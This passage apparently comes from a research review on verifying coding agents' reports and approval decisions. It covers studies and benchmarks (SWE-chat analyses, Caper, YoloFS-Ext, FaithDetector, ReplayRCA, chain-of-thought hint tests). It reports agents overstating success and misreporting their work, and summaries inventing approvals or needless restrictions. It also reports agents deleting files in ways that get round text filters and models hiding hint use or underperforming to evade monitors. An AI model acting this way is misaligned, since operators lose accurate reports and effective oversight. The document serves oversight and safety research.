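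### What reports leave out in everyday work

In OverclaimBench's tasks, a skipped file can matter a great deal. To see what reports leave out in everyday work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' real sessions with coding agents. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan P, its log L and its final report R.

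They define omission as 1 − m/n, where n is the number of actions in the log and m is the number of those actions that the report's claims refer to. A second measure, repair, measures how much more closely the report matches the plan than the log. To calculate it, they reduce the report (R), the plan (P) and the log (L) to sequences of steps, each labelled as one of six action types, such as read, write or execute. C(R, X) is the largest share of the report's steps that also occur in X in the same order, whether or not other steps come between them. Repair is C(R, P) − C(R, L).

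Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a program and run the tests. It reads the settings file and another file, edits the program, rereads it and edits it again, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it read the settings, edited the program and ran the tests.

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan P | read, write, execute |
| Log L | read, read, write, read, write |
| Report R | read, write, execute |

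The report refers to two of the five logged actions, so omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. All three of its steps occur in the plan, so C(R, P) is 1, but only two occur in the log, so C(R, L) is 2/3. Repair is therefore 1/3. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, which means that reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The method almost guarantees a figure this high, because each claim could match only one action. A statement that the agent had renamed a field in 39 files, for example, would count as mentioning a single edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. With those numbers, omission cannot be lower than 1 − 4/59, or about 93%, however well the agent chooses its claims.

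Every summary omits most of what happened, so an omission matters only if it would change the operator's decision. A report on the database migration can leave out fifty file reads but must include a failed attempt to restore the backup. The omission score does not distinguish between them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the score was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so the amount left out is a poor guide to whether work needs correcting. OverclaimBench's planted defects are closer to what an operator needs to know, because each could change a decision.

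The repair results concern plans, which operators sometimes approve in advance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure divergence from the plan as the share of planned steps that do not occur in the log in the planned order, which is 1/3 in the example. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports resembled the log when agents followed their plans, but more closely resembled the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it.

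Part of this correlation follows from the formula. At zero divergence, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the report shares at least as many steps with the log as with the plan, and repair cannot be positive. In general, repair cannot exceed divergence times the number of planned steps divided by the number of reported steps. This limit rises with divergence, but the formula doesn't force repair to rise towards it, as it did in the tests. The correlation also hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. An operator should therefore not take a report that matches an approved plan as confirmation that the agent carried out the plan.

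### Why a false-claim rate is hard to measure

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also calculated that 35.3% of claims had no support in the log, but they drew no conclusions from this figure. Simple rules had matched some claims to logged actions, and a language model had classified most of the rest. To test the model, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had classified, without seeing its labels. The model had marked 66 as supported, while the hand coding marked only 36. The two agreed on 55 claims, not much better than chance. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model had marked a claim as supported and the hand coding had not.

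In one session from this sample, the agent reported that all tests passed. It had searched the test files for pieces of text but had never run a test. In another, the agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. A language model used to check an agent's report could show the same leniency, so its judgments also need to be checked by hand.

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked reports by hand. They sampled reports from *SWE-chat*, at most one per session, and kept 435. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another verified the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but a missing test was not enough by itself. They found at least one unfaithful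 claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. Some claims could not be settled from the records, so the true share in the sample could be higher. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of these reports, not an estimate for the whole dataset.

### What kinds of claims are unfaithful

To find out what such claims look like, Yang and colleagues collected a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted the claims into four categories with eleven subtypes, which they later used to build an automatic detector.

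| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes, but they had gone to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks, but the directory listed ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for missing sound, although no test had isolated it. |
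| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version. |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories. The table counts only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so errors that are harder to spot are probably more common than it suggests.

One user asked an agent to repair a program whose database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and reported that this ensured the tables existed before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only when challenged. The routine was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

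In that case, the log would have confirmed that the agent edited the code as it reported, but the inference that the database therefore worked was false. Only 13 of the 339 claims in the sample misstated whether or when an action had occurred, or what it had changed. More often, as here, the agent had done real work but claimed a result that the work did not establish. An operator who checks only that each reported action is in the log would miss most of these errors. It would be better to check for evidence that links the action to the result, which is the purpose of the evidence field in the migration note.

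Handling a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent and tool time, with medians of 3 messages and 5.6 minutes. The recorded time excludes time the user spent reading or typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software and not the agent's report. The figures don't cover the effects of false claims that nobody challenged.

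Developers probably leave many false claims in agents' reports unchallenged. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. They found 16,118 such episodes. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them, or about 18 episodes per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37 of every 100 reports, although they looked at no more than one report per session. The studies used different standards, but the gap suggests that developers often miss false claims or deal with them silently. Agents in the Tang and Chen study rarely corrected problems of any kind unprompted. When the conversation showed a resolution, the developer had to object first in 91.49% of cases.

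Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of these problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems overall became less frequent. This is only weak evidence that misreporting is getting worse, because the growth was not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone, and command-line sessions, where misreporting makes up a larger share of problems, were concentrated in the later months.

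### Why the rates differ so much

The 37% and 80% figures are not comparable, so they don't show that agents report more honestly in real work than in OverclaimBench. The 80.4% is the share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews only. Among all runs, the share was 54.6%, but that isn't comparable with 37.24% either. OverclaimBench examines only statements about whether the agent covered all the files, and counts silence about a gap as misleading. Yang and colleagues examined every kind of claim about the work, but a report could leave out a serious problem and still contain no unfaithful claim. OverclaimBench also made thorough work difficult on purpose, while Yang and colleagues studied whatever tasks developers asked for.

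The closeness of 37.24% to the 35.3% that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich set aside can be misleading, because the first is a share of reports and the second is a share of claims. If 35.3% of claims were unsupported and the errors fell at random, about 82% of reports with four claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. The difference between 82% and 37.24% may come partly from the standard of proof, since a claim without a matching action in the log can still be a reasonable inference. Agreement between these studies would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because both use *SWE-chat* and the developers in it all chose to share their logs. *SWE-chat* also supplied more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed.

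The findings are more useful for deciding what to check first than for judging how far to trust the next report, since no single rate is enough for that judgment. The first thing to check is a claim of success or completeness that the operator's decision depends on.

### When the next reader is another agent

Agents also write summaries for themselves. When a long task fills the context window, many harnesses have the model summarise its work, then drop most of the earlier history and let the agent continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Often no person reads the summary, but it may restate an operator's decisions, such as an approval, a refusal or a condition.

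Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that agents reliably obeyed standing rules but broke them once compaction removed the rules from view. The effect was 8.3 times as large for an organisation's own policies as for hard safety norms. Local rules such as "do not change this table by any route" are the kind most at risk.

A summary can also contain rules and approvals that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested this with small open-weight models on invented office and coding tasks, each with a list of what the agent was allowed to do. In tasks not used to develop the method, 1.2% of the summaries from one model and 2.4% from the other contained a restriction with no basis in the record. False approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because the two AI readers that confirmed each case read only the summaries that a simple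 program had flagged. In one case, the summary presented the renaming of a folder as approved, although a person had withdrawn that approval two steps after giving it.

Chu tested whether such sentences affect behaviour by restoring each task to the moment of compaction and running the next stage several times, with the original summary and with the false sentence replaced by neutral filler. Replacing false claims of approval reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120. No runs had unauthorised actions when the agent had its full history instead of a summary. Chu chose to combine these runs after seeing earlier results, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 of 48.

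Removing a false restriction had a less certain effect. In the main planned test, it only lowered the number of runs with a request for confirmation from 126 to 119 out of 148, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many of these restrictions had followed a refusal. The agent had asked to act on the wrong target, the system had refused, and the summary then listed permission as a requirement for the right target too. Stating what was actually allowed cut the number of runs with requests to 43, but rule violations rose from 8 to 18. An operator who refuses a request can make this misunderstanding less likely by adding what the agent may do instead.

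Chu also replaced a vague sentence in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one limiting the requirement to actions for which the rules or the user's request demand approval. After this change, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the tasks used for development and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. In the development tasks, the number of runs with an unnecessary request for approval fell from 278 to 112 of 1,920, while necessary requests stayed about the same. However, the new wording could stop the agent from asking necessary questions wherever the rules are not written down.

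Larger models may behave differently, but Chu's checks on a few of them found too few false approvals to tell. Chu also recounts related problems that OpenAI reported from its own training runs. OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading later lowered the rate.

A harness can keep its own list of approvals instead of relying on the agent to remember them. In an exploratory test, Chu added the true permissions to the end of each summary, and unauthorised actions fell from 16 to 9 of 60 runs. When the summary also contained a false approval that Chu had planted, agents acted on it in 42 of 142 runs with the correction, compared with 53 without it, so a harness would also need to remove the false sentence.

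## Notes built from logs and observed effects

If the agent's own account is unreliable, a program can write the note instead, using evidence the agent did not write. The text of the command awaiting approval often does not determine what the command will do, so the program needs other evidence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs instructions stored in a file called the Makefile. In one workspace, the instructions for `clean` delete only the `build/` folder, which the second half of the command recreates. In another, they delete `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. A note based only on the request and the command would be the same in both workspaces, so an operator with no other information will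 either approve the deletion of the source code or block a harmless clean-up.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 52 of them, a filter that judged commands by their text was among the causes. Such a filter can block `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but an agent can delete the same file with `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python. The agent often can't tell the operator what a command did, either. Where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. The log is also little help if a command deletes files silently.

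### Running the command before deciding

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs each shell command and then asks the operator whether to make the result permanent. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Caper saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command there under `strace`, which records programs' requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network. Caper withholds the command's output until the operator decides.

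Most of the resulting trace concerns routine matters such as loading software libraries. Caper removes the accesses that the container makes on its own, then produces an effects report listing changed files, attempts to use the network, and output that the user would see. It finds changed files by comparing the workspace before and after, and shows the changed lines of small text files. For output and network attempts, it lists what the same process had read beforehand. The report also includes successful reads of password files and private keys, even if nothing followed.

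An approver then receives the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the effects report. In the tests, the approver was the language model GPT-5.6-luna. It has to judge the effects against the task, because deleting a folder may be what one user wanted and a serious loss for another. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason and an instruction not to attempt the same operation by another route.

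Caper does not run an allowed command a second time, so the agent cannot change a script between the approval and the run.

In one recorded case, the agent ran `scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and that, by its name, checks the other software the project depends on. The trace was 165 KB long and the effects report 3.4 KB. These were its main entries:

| Entry | Content |
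|---|---|
| Execution | Partial failure |
| Protected read | `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and access keys |
| Output | 165 bytes, after the same process had read `.env` and the script |
| Network | Three addresses, 16 connection attempts each, all failed |
| Lasting file changes | None |
| Coverage | 353 facts about files, three processes |

The approver blocked the command because reading credentials and contacting outside addresses went beyond a dependency check. That seems right, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues describe the script as trying to send the file out, but the report shows only that a process read `.env` and that the script then tried to connect. All the attempts went to port 53, which programs normally use to look up internet addresses. Because the network was switched off, nobody could see where the script would have connected next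 or what it would have sent. A harmless dependency checker might also look up an address, so reading the credentials is the suspicious part.

A report cut from 165 KB to 3.4 KB may list no deleted file because there was none, because the deletion is among the omitted entries, or because the command timed out before reaching it. Caper therefore always includes whether the command finished, how many events of each kind it observed, included and left out, and whether any network replies were simulated. When a report exceeds its target of about 4 KB, it cuts other details first. This information partly fills the "not checked" field of the migration note, because a program can count what it omitted, though it can't list questions that nobody thought to ask.

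### Dangerous commands and their safe twins

An approver that blocks everything prevents all harm, so a useful test must also measure false blocks. Wu and colleagues built such a test, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects by Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The harmful step is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Every dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, but without the harmful step in the tool's code, so blocking the twin's command is always a false block.

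They also used SABER, a set of 682 development tasks in which the straightforward way to meet the request, or an instruction planted in a file, leads to harm such as a leaked password. SABER has no twins. The table compares Caper with three of the six existing systems they tested. CARE checks commands mainly against fixed rules, and Claude Code Auto Mode is the automatic approver in Anthropic's coding agent. YoloFS, by Zhong and colleagues, holds file changes in a staging area, shows the agent a summary after each command and lets the agent undo the changes.

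| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With the other three systems, all language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, at least 16.0% of SABER tasks and 62.7% of dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. Each system attempted each task only once, but the gaps are much larger than chance would explain. For YoloFS-Ext, the 95% interval is 4.0 to 14.7% for Caper and 26.7 to 44.9% for YoloFS. The cleanest comparison is inside Claude Code, where Wu and colleagues replaced the built-in approver with Caper and kept the agent and the approver's model the same. The share of tasks ending in harm fell by about a third on SABER, to 10.0%,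 and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext, to 6.9%.

Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without any approval to 48.6%, while the share it declined or paused rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. Because these tasks have no twins, we can't tell how many of those blocks were necessary, and the 1.0% false-block rate applies only to YoloFS-Ext. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring before using it. Under the original scoring, Caper's rate was 9.0% and the best existing system's was 16.0%.

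The comparison is a little unfair to YoloFS, which relies on the user to review the staged changes at the end. Wu and colleagues scored the state before that review, so a careful user might still have rejected the harmful changes counted in the 35.3%. The comparison does show how agents respond to an accurate list of their own changes. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and three of those runs ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

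### Predicted effects and observed effects

Tracing every command requires a sandbox, but a language model can predict what a command will do by reading the relevant files. Wu and colleagues gave their approver each kind of evidence on YoloFS-Ext.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
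| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations did, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. Observations helped mainly with the safe twins. With predictions, the approver blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins. These included every twin with a compiled program, which the predicting model could not read, but also about half of the twins with readable code.

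Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful, and a note based on predictions flags every harmful action and 61.8% of the harmless ones. Only 1.6% of flagged actions are then harmful. That is below the migration's 2% break-even point, so an operator who cannot check should approve flagged actions too, which makes the flag useless. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and 1.0% of twins. At those rates, about 46% of flagged actions would be harmful, and the operator should reject them.

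Without the changed lines, harm in the overwriting tasks rose from 3 cases to 10, while harm in the deletion tasks hardly changed. A deletion is obvious from a list of files, but an overwritten file appears only with a new size. In one task, a deployment tool reduced `src/app.js` from 29 bytes to 11, and only the changed lines showed that the comment `// removed` had replaced the code. In another, a database migration also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command as possible data loss without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. The block was correct, but a smaller file is weak evidence of harm, since a legitimate migration that removes an old column could also shrink the database. For a database, a list of changed tables and row counts would be more useful.

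The approver must also be able to use the better evidence. When a weaker model was the approver, observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the number of harmed tasks rose from 26 to 34.

A second group, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), found less benefit from observation in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, which tested agents on digital office workflows and simulated household tasks. Models often missed more risks when predicting several steps ahead than when predicting the next step. Their overall accuracy could still hold up because most actions are harmless and easy to classify. In the workflow tests with Qwen3.5-27B, blocking actions based on predictions raised a safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100, while running each action in a sandbox and reporting the actual result gave 84.7.

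The difference probably comes from the type of harm. In YoloFS-Ext, a single command does all the damage, so one accurate effects report is enough to catch it. The workflow test penalises breaches of permissions and information boundaries over a whole task, and an accurate account of one step can't prevent a later breach. Zhao and colleagues also show why a safety score alone is a poor guide. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7 because the guard had mostly stopped the agent from working.

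### What a trial run leaves out

An effects report covers only what happens inside the container. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an email or a change to a remote database, so Wu and colleagues switch the network off, and actions that need it fail in the trial run. The command in the migration note connects to the live database on another machine, so Caper would report a failed connection to `db-prod-1` and nothing about phone numbers. The developer could instead run the script on a copy of the database inside the container, which would show the column disappearing. To show whether anything else broke, the container would also need copies of the billing and delivery software. Wu and colleagues suggest sending network traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder, so that the report would at least include the request.

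The report also describes only one execution, so a program that depends on the date or on chance may behave differently next time. A malicious program could detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions. Neither benchmark contains a program built to evade Caper. File edits that the agent makes through its own editing tool bypass Caper, although a later command that runs the edited code would reveal its effects.

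In all these results, a model read the reports and made the decisions. The median report on SABER was 0.9 KB, short enough for a person to read in under a minute, and the model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they would reach similar decisions. Their decisions may depend on the interface as well as the evidence, especially if they receive dozens of reports an hour.

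### Checking a report claim by claim

An agent's report on a finished job may contain many claims, and the operator needs to know which ones the log supports. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check this. It picks out the checkable claims in the report and searches the records of the preceding work for evidence on each one. Four categories of unfaithful claim from the team's earlier analysis guide the search. FaithDetector then marks each claim as faithful or unfaithful and attaches the relevant excerpt and a reason.

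Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that they had labelled by hand. For comparison, they gave the same records to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The F1 score for unfaithful claims combines precision, the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the method flags. The approximate counts in the table follow from the published rates.

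| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found, out of about 483 | 420 | 288 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of about 1,873 | 42 | 78 |

An operator who pastes a report and its log into a strong model and asks for errors would therefore miss about two in five unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector misses about one in eight. The higher miss rate fits the leniency that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in the model that checked claims for them. The test doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's method made the difference. The labels and categories also come from the same team and the same collection of sessions, so the result may be worse elsewhere.

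Whether some of FaithDetector's verdicts are mistakes depends on how much proof a reader wants. In one session, the agent reported that an installation command had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command, which normally creates it, succeeded. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. That is too strict for a routine file but would be sensible for a backup.

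### What a link to the log can establish

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) turn an agent's session log into a graph that a reviewer can follow from a claim back to the log. A program first copies the log into a set of records without interpreting it. A language model then groups the records into steps and adds labelled links: an action "produces" a file, a change is "checked_by" a test, and a result "supports" a claim. The records are as reliable as the log, but the model can get the groups and links wrong, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records available beside the graph. They demonstrate the system on two sessions but have not tested whether it helps reviewers make better decisions.

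In one of those sessions, an agent added a function to NetworkX, an open-source software library. The function's first version passed its tests. The agent then looked up how the library handles missing items, added code for that case, wrote another test and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing run. The graph showed which behaviour each run had tested, and therefore which behaviour the claim of success covered.

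A link to the log can show that an action took place and what it returned, which is often enough to support a claim about an action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 62.7% of the claims in agents' reports were about actions and 32.0% were about outcomes. A claim about an outcome needs a link to an action that checked the outcome. For example, a link to the edit supports "I changed the login page", but "The login page works" needs a link to a test of the page, because the edit would be in the log whether or not the page worked. Likewise, the claim that the phone numbers in the migration example are safe needs a link to a customer-by-customer comparison, not to the copying step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark every outcome claim for which the log contains no verifying action.

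A check may also cover less than the claim it supports. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it with a simulated client and told the user it should start normally. The test had passed in 19 milliseconds, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it with the real services. In another case, an agent kept only the line of a code checker's output that showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean." That line can appear even when the checker has found errors, and a later run did find one. Someone following a link should look at what the check covered and whether it ran after the last change. A program can compare the times, but judging coverage usually takes knowledge of the task.

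### Whether stepping in would have helped

A log shows what followed from the decision that somebody made, but not what would have followed from a different one. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure the difference in a simulated online shop whose state they can restore exactly. They return to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with another and let the same agent carry on alone, five times. Agents sometimes recover unaided, so they also run five continuations from the same point with the original action. The score, which they call causal repair, is

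causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because the required email was missing or incomplete. Seven models proposed replacement emails that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email, a causal repair of 80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of the five continuations then succeeded, compared with three in five for the original refund, so its correction scored −60. Without the replay, an operator might have found this correction as plausible as the others.

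Canale and Soulis used the same method to test five models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor read the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it. It could replace only one action per run, and nobody told it whether the run would fail. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in | Average causal repair in failing runs | False alarms |
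|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, but success rates rose by less than half. Finding an action that would fix the problem was harder than noticing that a run was in trouble. Noticing was probably easier than it would be in real work, because Canale and Soulis kept only runs that nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded when replayed. False alarms did almost no damage because the agent usually completed the task anyway, but an operator who wrongly denies a command can't count on the agent to do so.

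The supervisors read whole runs, so their scores are weak evidence of how well someone would decide from a short note. Researchers could still use the method to compare notes by replaying the decisions people make from different versions. The method needs an environment that can be restored exactly, so it would work with a test database but not with a live shop.

A model can explain failures well without being as good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis showed GPT-6.1 Sol complete runs and told it that they had failed. Its corrections scored 45.2 points, close to the best of 13 models, but its score for intervening live on the same runs was 14.5 points lower. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear gap. In 81% of its live interventions, GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read a document or an order, often early in the run, whereas the other supervisors more often redid the pending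 action. After reading, the agent still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake. An operator who rejects a wrong refund and tells the agent to reread the policy takes the same risk, which stating the correct amount would avoid.

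## What stated reasoning, confidence and internal activations can add

Logs and effects reports show what an agent did, but not why. In the migration example, they don't show whether the agent considered the billing software, how confident it was that the phone numbers were safe, or whether it treated "data already copied" as only an inference. A note could draw on three more sources: the reasoning the agent writes before acting, the confidence it states, and the numbers computed inside the model as it works. Operators can conclude less from each of these than they might expect.

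### Testing stated reasoning with planted hints

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may not give the actual reason for the answer or action, even though it reads like an explanation.

Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model uses it and whether its stated reasoning acknowledges this. *CRoS* (2026) describes a version that keeps only questions the model answers correctly without help, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint is the likely cause. The score is the share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. A model that switches on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those 40 scores 25%.

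*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and found that, for some kinds of hint, the models mentioned the hints they used as little as 25% of the time. Also in 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that a model can follow a hint silently only if it can work out what the hint means without writing anything down. Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely did so when the hint required a calculation.

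*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received 60 multiple-choice science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A simple hint was a tag containing the letter of a wrong answer. A complex hint was a rule such as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C.

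The experiment measured how often a model followed a hint without admitting it, minus how often it chose the same answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but almost always showed this. The results don't show whether models were unable to work out the complex hints silently or were less willing to follow them once they had written them out.

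If the same holds for agents, written reasoning is most informative about decisions that took some work. A simple influence may not appear there. For example, an agent might skip the billing check because the request called the phone column "unused", but never mention that word in its reasoning.

Models also differ in how much they can work out without writing down their reasoning. On hints that required long multiplication, writing out the steps improved Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, compared with 44 to 56 for GPT-5.5. Models usually wrote out the steps even when they could have followed a hint without doing so. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

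They also compared successive training stages of OLMo-3, an open model. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model often derived the right answer, noticed that the planted one differed, and wrote that it would defer to the planted one. After the next stage, it followed hints less often but was more likely to argue for the planted answer and present the argument as its own. An operator would probably find the later reasoning more convincing, although it is less accurate about where the answer came from.

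The choice of text for the note also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recounts tests of twelve open-weight models in which a keyword search found acknowledgments of hints in 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. A note based on the final answer alone would have missed most of these acknowledgments. The figures depend on the method, since a keyword search can show that a text mentions a hint but not that the model admits relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that two automatic methods of judging faithfulness gave overall scores of 69.7% and 82.6% in the same study.

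Published hint tests do not yet seem to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models, but their developers have reported related results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was given such instructions, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the models Anthropic has tested that are best at controlling their reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

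Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the problem to grow as models become more intelligent, partly because better base models can solve more tasks without written reasoning. That would weaken the protection that Emmons and colleagues identified, because fewer calculations would have to appear in the text.

A note can therefore report what the agent wrote, for example "Before running the command, the agent wrote that nothing reads this column." It can't justifiably state that the agent ran the command because it believed this.

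### Whether stated confidence matches success

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent succeeds. For example, a calibrated agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 35. If it states 73% confidence every time, it is overconfident by 38 points. If it states 35% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the operator still can't tell which tasks to check. If it states 90% for every success and 80% for every failure, it is badly calibrated, but an operator who knew this pattern could pick out all the failures. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures, as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The agent scores 0.5 in the first two cases, no better than chance, and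 1 in the third.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the first agent's chance of success before work started and again after reading the finished code. It could not run tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code |
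|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All the models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after reading the finished code than before the work began, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the first estimate was a 45% chance of success because the agent might lack the exact name of a setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the model read the code, but the code failed.

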